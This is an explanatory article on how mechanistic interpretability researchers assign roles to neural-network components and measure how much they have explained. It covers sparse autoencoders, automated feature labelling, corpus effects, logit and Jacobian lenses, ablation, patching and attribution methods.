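# How interpretability researchers assign roles to parts of a neural network and report how much they have explained

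## What it means to give a part of a model a role, and to say how much is explained

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by studying the calculations inside it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, are set by an automatic training process. Engineers choose the layout and the training data but not what each piece of the network will do, so researchers have to find that out after training. They describe what individual pieces do, for example that a certain unit detects the colour blue. They also report how much of the network, or of some behaviour, such findings account for, usually as a percentage.

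### From text to next-word probabilities

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each position it keeps a running vector, a list of numbers that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

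The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model has learned for that token. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron block (MLP). Every head and every block reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After $\ell$ layers the vector is therefore a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write in essence as

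$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and the two terms in the bracket are what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer $k$ have added. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which for a given input does little more than rescale the contributions.)

Attention heads move information between positions. In "The capital of France is", a head can bring information from the position of "France" to the last position. An MLP block transforms the information at each position separately, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen in these blocks.

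At the end of the stack, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities: $p_i = e^{l_i} / \sum_j e^{l_j}$. Suppose there are only three tokens, and "Paris" has a logit of 4, "Lyon" 2 and "Rome" 1. Their probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit for "Paris" is also a sum, which includes a separate contribution from each head. If one head supplied 3 of the 4 points, subtracting those 3 points lowers the logit for "Paris" to 1 and its probability to 21 percent. This additivity makes it sensible to ask what one part contributed, but it covers only the direct contribution, because the same head also changed the vector that every later layer read.

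### Neurons and the dispute over superposition

An MLP block consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the vector at the current position, then adds that activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A neuron would be a neuron for blue if it were strongly active on the word "blue" and almost inactive elsewhere, and if increasing its activation pushed the output towards blue things.

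Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

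The most influential explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one thing, such as "this text is Korean". A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network began to store extra ones in directions that were not at right angles. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Five directions spread evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so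 a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour. A threshold can remove false readings of that size, and rare features are seldom active at the same time.

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity researchers observe, but there are others. Bricken and colleagues give a small example of polysemanticity without superposition. Four equally common situations each call for a different next token, and the network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network predicts perfectly there and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two situations, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower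 loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron.

Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and attributes the muddled neurons of InceptionV1, the image model that supplied the classic examples, to architectural faults and weak tools. This disagreement affects any percentage reported as explained, because which units to count depends on who is right.

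### Learned features, circuits and ablation

A researcher who accepts superposition needs a way to recover the features from the mixture. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_j$ is how active that feature is, which is zero for most features at any given moment. (In practice there is also a constant offset.) Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the $z_j$. At the word "Paris", an SAE might rewrite the activation as 3 times one direction plus 1 times another, plus a remainder it doesn't capture. Training produces only numbers, so people or a language model name the directions afterwards, in this case perhaps "French cities" and "capitals". Bricken and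 colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons.

An SAE reproduces the activation it reads, while a transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so that it can replace the block. Given the vector at "France", a transcoder might use a "names of countries" feature to approximate what the block would have added there.

A component can be an attention head, a neuron, a whole MLP block or a learned feature. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out some behaviour. In the best-known circuit, one head marks each position with the token that came before it, and a later head uses these marks to continue repeated phrases. For example, if "Potter" followed the first "Harry" in a text, the circuit predicts "Potter" after the second.

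Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing its activation and seeing how the output changes. They commonly replace the activation with zero, the component's average over many texts, or its value on a different text. Subtracting the head's 3 points from "Paris" was a simple ablation, limited to the direct effect. Using the value from a different text is close to activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) give the example of patching activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. They add that this test finds only the components that carry the difference between the two prompts. It misses whatever makes the model answer with a city at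 all, because that is the same in both runs.

### Two kinds of claim

A role claim is a claim about what one component of a model does. For example, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John". A coverage claim gives the fraction of a stated whole that has been explained.

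A claim about what a part of a model does can be true even if we don't know how much of the behaviour that part explains. For example, researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues accept this finding, but point out that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere or in other ways. Researchers can also find a set of parts that explains much of a behaviour without knowing what each part does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers can have such a list before anyone has described any of the neurons on it.

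Coverage claims are the harder of the two to read, because "the whole" can be at least four different things:

- the number of components, so that coverage is the share of them with a known role;
- the variance of the activations, meaning how much they vary around their average, so that coverage is the share of that variation which a dictionary reproduces;
- the behaviour on a task, so that coverage is how much of the model's performance survives when only the explained components do the work;
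- the set of prompts, so that coverage is the share of them on which the explanation holds.

An explanation can account for most of the variance in a layer's activity and still miss the part that affects a particular behavior. Suppose a layer's activity consists of four unrelated features at right angles to each other, so that their variances add up. Feature A accounts for 90 percent of the variance, B for 8 percent, and C and D for 1 percent each. Only D affects whether the next verb is singular or plural.

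| Features explained | Share of components | Share of variance | Share of the verb task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 90% | none |
| A, B and C | 75% | 99% | none |
| D | 25% | 1% | all |

Someone who understands A, B and C can report explaining 99 percent of the variance without knowing anything about how the model handles verbs. The share explained depends just as much on the prompts. If the test sentences are replaced with computer code, D may never fire and B may determine where a bracket closes, so a complete explanation of the model's behavior on the original sentences would explain none of its behavior on the code.

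Counts of components also have a weakness, because the researcher often chooses the total number of components. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer. Four hundred labelled features would be 78 percent of the smallest dictionary and 0.3 percent of the largest.

Papers often use several of these wholes together, because they suit different questions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in its expert blocks (the sub-networks that the model selects for each token), the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Given written descriptions of neurons, a second model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, as against random text. Simulating the neurons from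 their descriptions repaired 73 percent of the restorable damage from removing them. The wholes here are the activations at each token, a set of test passages, and the restorable damage from removing neurons. None of the figures is the share of the model that anyone understands. The first is especially easy to misread, because the strongest 7.8 percent of activations belong to different neurons from one token to the next, so labeling a fixed 7.8 percent of the neurons would not be enough.

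A share can also move in the opposite direction from the count behind it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share kept fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number kept rose about twentyfold. The largest model therefore looks simpler by share, even though explaining its neurons one by one would take much more work.

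When researchers report how much of a model they have explained, the set of prompts the figure covers is the easiest thing to leave out. A task circuit is defined by a dataset of queries, and it succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects to the recent neuron results on this ground, and recalls that the field set out to explain and predict behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A high figure on ordinary text is weak evidence that an explanation will hold for such behaviour.

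### Why the evidence is indirect

Training a neural network produces weights but no record of what each neuron is for. Researchers do know the right answer in models they build for the purpose, for instance by compiling a simple program into the weights. Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data for their toy models because they had no ground truth for the features in real ones. In a trained language model, a component's "role" is a researcher's summary of what makes it active and what effects follow.

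Researchers rely on measurable proxies for a component's role, and each kind can mislead. The texts that make a component fire may not reveal what it contributes. An automated description of when the "John" neuron activates does not mention John, yet the neuron adds that name both when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Weights can also mislead. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a large weight can join two components that are never active together on real text, and so suggest a function that does not exist. Ablation comes closest to a direct test, but replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the conditions in which the remaining parts work. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that, as a result,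 the standard scores can rank the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher.

Researchers have no agreed metric for settling such conflicts. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that they had looked for a single number to measure whether their dictionary was working and had found nothing satisfactory. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still listed the lack of accepted metrics for how faithful and complete explanations are among the field's main problems.

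Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into decomposing the network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions, and they complain that researchers have too often treated a description as a conclusion when it was only a hypothesis. In practice, an investigator picks the components, labels each one by the inputs that activate it and by what it changes, and tests the label on new text. The investigator then measures coverage, which can mean how many components have a role, how much internal activity a dictionary captures, how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for, or how much of a single answer can be traced through an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their influence on each other. The investigator repeats these measurements on controls, such as random directions, before deciding how to word the claim. The order matters because early errors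 affect later measurements. If a wrong label passes testing, for example, its component is still counted as having a known role.

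## Labelling a component by the inputs that make it fire

The most common way to label a neuron or a learned feature is to collect passages of text that make it fire and describe what they have in common. A language model can write the description, so researchers can apply the method to millions of components. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline of this kind.

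"Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models" uses one language model to label the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features of another. The researchers ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model in batches of 256 tokens and recorded how strongly each feature fired at every token. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fired, marked the tokens where it fired, and listed the strengths. They then asked a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe the pattern briefly. The prompt includes a worked example in which the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the description is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

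People can write the labels too, but it isn't clear how much better theirs are. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Llama, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human scored about equally well. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, generally found human labels more reliable than those from their automated pipeline. The results may differ because Paulo and colleagues were comparing scores over many features, while Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues were working out how a model produced its answer to one prompt, where a single wrong label can spoil the explanation.

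### Strong and weak examples

The simplest choice is to show the labeller only the passages where the component fires most strongly. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons then look as if they respond to only one thing. Learned features have the same problem. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one of the active features fired more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". A label based on its strongest examples might mention only "synergy", which would not explain the feature's role in an answer about basketball.

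Weak activations are harder to describe. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of their training tokens. When the feature was strongly active, 98 percent of the tokens were in Arabic script. When it was barely active, only 25 percent were, though that is still about 190 times the base rate. The label "Arabic script" is therefore wrong for most of the weakest activations. Bricken and colleagues care most about the strong activations because these change the model's output more.

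A common compromise is to sample from several bands of activation, which researchers define in different ways. For their human ratings, Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the maximum into 11 bands of equal width. Others use quantiles, which put an equal number of examples in each band. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, and 900 of those activations are below a tenth of its maximum. Ten bands of equal width would put all 900 in one band, whereas ten quantiles would spread them across nine, so the labeller would see mostly weak examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, sample ten documents across quantiles and add a band of documents in which the feature never fires.

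Paulo and colleagues give an example of each kind of failure. From the passages that activated one feature most strongly, their labeller described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. From passages across the whole range of activation, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. When a model used these descriptions to judge which passages would activate the feature, it was right 74 percent of the time with the narrow description and 93 percent with the wider one. For another feature, the strongest passages gave the better description. They were clearly about food and leftovers, and the description based on them scored 89 percent. Given passages from the whole range, the labeller missed this pattern and wrote about prepositions, articles and words of possession, which scored 54 percent, barely better than guessing.

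On average, sampling examples across the range of activation strengths gave better descriptions than using only the strongest ones. But *SAGE* (2025) objects to labels written in one pass, because a single description may not be enough for a feature that responds to several distinct patterns. It instead uses an agent that proposes several explanations, tests them on the model and revises them.

In these experiments, more examples raised the scores slightly on average before the gain levelled off, and the length of each passage made little difference on average. But Paulo and colleagues expect 32 tokens to be too few for features that depend on a longer stretch of text.

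Where the passage ends also matters. These models read from left to right, so nothing after a token can affect what fires on it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows the labeller only the token itself and up to 32 tokens before it. Dugan and colleagues centre the passage on the token with the strongest activation, so the labeller also sees what came next. This can help identify a feature that predicts the next word, but it can also lead the labeller to describe the text that follows instead of what made the feature fire.

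### How the corpus changes the label

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much a label can depend on the text researchers use. They studied BERT, an early language model, and treated each of the 768 numbers in its representation of a sentence as a neuron. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described events on particular dates, and the sentences from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Researchers who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear and consistent label.

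Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or random sentences. Both saw a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. But each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Top examples for randomly chosen directions in BERT's activation space showed patterns about as often as those for neurons, in 82 percent of sets. A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a role of its own.

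Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences near each other, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and alike, but what they have in common changes with the dataset. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy are alpine and those in Brazil are tropical, though "north" means neither. Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, who differed widely in how many patterns they saw. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any label on several datasets.

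Current pipelines use broader corpora, and Paulo and colleagues found that their descriptions scored about as well on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, as on their web sample. But individual features' scores can change a lot even when the average is stable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compared the Pile with C4, another general collection, and found that the ten features with the best-scoring descriptions on one overlapped with the top ten on the other no more than expected by chance. On most of their measures, the same happened when they drew different passages from a single corpus. They ask researchers to report which corpus they used, how they chose examples, how many separate draws they made and which model wrote the descriptions.

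Which components can be labelled also depends on the corpus. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that an average of 15 percent per layer never fired on their 10 million tokens of web text. On the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1 percent never fired, so a feature left unlabelled with one corpus may fire on different text.

These problems carry over when researchers reuse published labels for a new task. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Gemma 3 to grade news summaries and found 140 features whose firing tracked expert ratings. The public database Neuronpedia had labels for 113 of them, all written by a small language model from each feature's strongest examples. Of these labels, 36 were about numbers or quantities, 21 were about code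 or markup, and only a few related to writing quality.

The labels about numbers may be partly right, since the researchers recorded the activations just before the model gave its score. But Haldar and colleagues point out that a label made from general web text describes what a feature does on that text. A feature that fires on numerals in arithmetic could also help predict a summary's quality, and its label would not show this.

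### Addition, where every input can be checked

Researchers usually can't tell how often such labels are wrong, because nobody can list every text that might make a feature fire. Two-digit addition is an exception. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, all 10,000 problems of the form "a+b=" with both numbers from 0 to 99. For each feature of a transcoder they had trained on the model, they plotted which problems made the feature fire. On this task, the plot completely describes when the feature fires.

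The plots showed that the researchers had made many mistakes when they labelled the same features from ordinary text. One feature, which they write as "_6 + _9", fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36+59. The researchers had concluded from text examples that it fires whenever the sum ends in 5.

| Problem | Does the sum end in 5? | Does the "_6 + _9" feature fire? |
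|---|---|---|
| 36+59=95 | yes | yes |
| 16+29=45 | yes | yes |
| 32+43=75 | yes | no |
| 47+18=65 | yes | no |
| 36+58=94 | no | no |

The mistake is easy to make because someone labelling the feature from text sees only examples like the first two rows, where the number after the equals sign ends in 5. The researchers say they were going by what followed the feature in its contexts. The feature also directly raises the probability of numbers ending in 5, which supports the same label. Sampling weaker activations, the usual remedy, did not prevent the error. The displays that Ameisen and colleagues use for labelling include examples from the maximum activation down towards zero, but the feature fires in all of them.

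Of the 10,000 problems, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5. Only 100 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in that order, or 200 if either order counts. The wrong label therefore fits every problem on which the feature fires, but it also fits at least 800 on which the feature stays inactive. A researcher would need examples like those in the third and fourth rows to notice the error. Ordinary text contains few of them, and a random selection of passages in which the feature is inactive will rarely include an addition problem.

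The error matters because it hides a step in the calculation. The input to a feature, before the threshold that decides whether it fires, is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If $p(a,b)$ is that input for the problem $a+b$, then

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

because both sides add up the same four contributions. Suppose the feature fires when $p$ is above zero. If it fires on 1+4 and on 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature then also fires on 1+3 or 2+4, which do not add up to 5. A feature that reads only the two numbers therefore can't detect a given sum in general. It needs intermediate features for particular pairs of digits, such as "_6 + _9" and "_7 + _8", which then feed a feature for sums ending in 5. Someone who gives the intermediate feature the label of the final one will conclude that the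 model already has the last digit of the answer, and will miss how it got there.

The researchers also had trouble distinguishing features that track the approximate size of a sum at different scales. In other cases, they couldn't tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in the dataset. They expect labelling to be much harder in less orderly areas, such as the many degrees of refusal, where no complete plot can reveal the errors.

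### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label can name the right topic but be far too general. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Text written to match that label did not activate the feature. The feature responds to the programming language Dart, and text written to match that narrower description activated it strongly.

How specific a label should be depends partly on the size of the dictionary. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrower features often replace a single broader one, an effect Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of the three fired mainly on letters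 and another on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it fired on base64 strings that decode to readable text. Labelling all three "base64" would be accurate but wouldn't explain why the dictionary has three separate features.

*FADE* (2025) suggests that a slightly inaccurate description that would work on a smaller dictionary can fail on a larger one, because splitting makes each feature cover less.

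Splitting can also leave gaps in more general features, when a specific feature fires in place of the general one. This is called feature absorption. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that does not fire on New York or Los Angeles, because those cities have their own features.

SAE training can encourage this. Suppose the model represents New York as one unit of "US city" plus one unit of "New York", at right angles. An SAE with a feature for each must activate both at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the New York feature instead points along the combined direction, it can reproduce the same activation by itself at strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Training penalises the total, so it favours the second arrangement, and the general feature stays inactive on New York.

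Top examples will not reveal such a gap, because they include only cities on which the feature fires. Bricken and colleagues found similar gaps in their Arabic-script feature by looking at random examples. The feature failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", and another Arabic-script feature fired on exactly those instances.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a label was too general. They label many features "say X", meaning that the feature makes the model more likely to output the word X. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say during" feature would be. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew.

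Each of these features may respond to a recognisable kind of context in which "during" comes next. If so, an accurate label would name that context as well as the word. The researchers often group such features by hand and give each group one label. They say this takes a lot of work, probably loses information, and makes it hard to study whether a mechanism carries over to other prompts, where different members may be active.

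## Labelling a component by what it changes

A label such as "say during" is a claim about output because it names the word that a feature makes more likely. Researchers can examine such a claim without collecting texts, by looking at what the component adds to the residual stream and what effect that has. The methods that need the least compute multiply the component's output by a matrix, while those that need the most run the model again with part of it altered.

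### Reading an output vector as words

Because the final residual-stream vector is a sum, the unembedding can also score a single term of it. For a component that writes the vector $v$, the scores are

$$W_U\,\text{norm}(v)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's final normalisation. The component promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. If $v$ is the whole residual stream after some layer, the same calculation is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It gives the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing.

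Direct logit attribution measures what a component contributed on one prompt. For a neuron with activation $a$ and output vector $w$, the contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

$$\frac{a\,(w \cdot u_t)}{s}$$

where $u_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for that token and $s$ is the scale that the normalisation divides by on this prompt. Suppose $w \cdot u_t$ is 0.5 for "Paris" and −0.1 for "Rome", the activation is 4 and the scale is 2. The neuron then adds 1 to the logit for "Paris" and subtracts 0.2 from the logit for "Rome".

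Both readings take almost no compute, but they miss whatever a component does through later layers. An early layer may also use different directions for the same words. *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens returned "been", "not" and "a". It showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

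### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction for this change of coordinates. They compute how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final residual stream, at the same position and at every later position $t'$. For one prompt the answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and a thousand prompts of general text, which leaves one matrix per layer:

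$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies an activation by this matrix before applying the unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. To see how they can differ, suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, which stand for "spider" and "legs" at the end of the model. The later layers usually add twice the second number to the first and then set the second to zero. The logit lens decodes a middle-layer activation of (0, 1) as "legs". The J-lens turns it into (2, 0) and decodes it as "spider", the word the activation would eventually promote. On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first from layer 22 to layer 24, before the logit lens showed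 the word at all.

The average is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from the word's use in one prompt. An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix to each layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate step and show the answer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains why this would happen. A fitted predictor picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept, including ideas that only later layers compute. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing.

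The review also attributes most of the J-lens's measured gain over the logit lens to the inclusion of later positions. Versions limited to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens. This fits the way a model reading "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" at once, though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

A word in the readout is still only a hypothesis about what the activation does. To test it, Gurnee and colleagues swap two words. They read how far the activation extends along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchange the two amounts and leave the rest alone. If the columns of $V$ are the two directions, $c = V^\dagger h$ holds the two amounts ($V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$) and $\sigma$ exchanges them, then

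$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6 instead of 8 as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. But swaps often fail. In a wider test, which included prompts about a country's capital, language or continent, swaps at ordinary strength gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and swaps at double strength did so in 101.

A successful swap can also show that a label covers only some of a concept's uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model uses the J-lens direction to name the language or reason about it, and uses some other part of the activation to keep writing in it. J-lens directions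 account for at most a tenth of the variance of the activations, so the method cannot describe most of what a layer represents.

The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers can't interpret some later ones either. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the noise to averaging in erratic derivatives from some positions. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group and learns how to weight the groups, mostly by discarding the bad ones. It still ends with one matrix per layer, and it found intermediate steps more reliably on their tests.

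### Ablation and patching

Ablation tests whether a component matters to the model as it runs. If $L$ is some measure of the output, such as the logit for "Paris", the effect of component $c$ is

$$\Delta_c = L(\text{model}) - L(\text{model with } a_c \text{ replaced by } \tilde{a}_c)$$

The replacement $\tilde{a}_c$ determines what the test measures. Suppose a component outputs about 5, varying by 0.5 depending on the text. Replacing its output with zero also removes the constant, and later layers may fail because they were never trained on inputs without it. Replacing it with 5 removes only the part that depends on the text. In both cases, a large effect shows that the model relied on the component, but not what the component did. Ablating either a head that carried "France" or one that set the scale for every later layer could ruin the answer.

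Activation patching is more specific because it takes the replacement activation from a second prompt that differs in one respect. The logits below are invented for the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". Each patched run uses the Italy prompt, with one head's activation copied from the France run.

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| France prompt | 5 | 1 | +4 |
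| Italy prompt | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Italy prompt, head A from the France run | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Italy prompt, head B from the France run | 1.2 | 4.8 | −3.6 |

The usual score is the fraction of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{Italy}}}{L_{\text{France}} - L_{\text{Italy}}}$$

For head A this is (2 + 4)/8, or 75 percent, and for head B it is 5 percent. Head A therefore carries most of the information that separates the two prompts. That information may be the country or already the capital, and this experiment doesn't distinguish between them. A researcher could copy the same activation into "The language of Italy is". If the model then answers "French", the head probably carries the country.

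A component's score also depends on the direction of the patch, and may be zero in one direction and 100 percent in the other. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, spoiling one in a good run changes nothing, because the other still works, while repairing one in a bad run restores the answer completely. If the answer needs both heads, spoiling one in a good run loses the answer, and repairing only one in a bad run doesn't restore it.

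### Gradient approximations

Patching needs a separate run for each component. The models that Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, which is manageable, but they also have 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes with that activation:

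$$\Delta_c \approx (a'_c - a_c) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation on the original prompt and $a'_c$ is the activation on the altered one. The estimate is good when the output changes linearly with the activation and poor when the output levels off. Suppose a neuron's activation falls from 2 to 0 between the two prompts, and the logit for "Paris" equals three times the activation up to a ceiling of 3, which it reaches at an activation of 1. The true effect is a drop of 3, but the logit is flat at an activation of 2, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero.

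Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) takes the gradient at $m$ points on the straight line between the two inputs and averages the results:

$$\Delta_c \approx (a'_c - a_c) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}\right|_{x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}$$

In the example, the slope is 3 over half of the line and 0 over the other half, so it averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the change of −2 gives the correct drop of 3. In a real network, the components don't move in a straight line when the input does, so the estimate remains approximate. Relevance patching (RelP) still multiplies by the change, but it replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution as it passes back from layer to layer.

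These approximations can give very different results. Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same examples with EAP-IG and RelP and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36. When they used each method to select the most important heads and blocks for a task, the two selections shared only 23 percent of their combined members, whereas EAP-IG's selections for two different tasks shared 56 percent. The choice of method can therefore affect which components look important more than the choice of task does. Arora and colleagues use gradient-based attribution on individual neurons, where patching every one would be impractical. Researchers can check the few highest-scoring components by patching them, but this won't recover components that the approximation wrongly scored near zero.

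### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the residual stream and records how the output changes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Another version holds a feature's activation at a chosen high value. If adding the vector makes a model write about war, the vector is enough to cause this at that strength. But the model may never use the vector that way on real text. For example, the researcher might set the feature to 50 when it only reaches 5 on real text. Neuronpedia, which offers Jacobian lenses for 36 open models, notes that swaps easily overshoot in the smaller ones.

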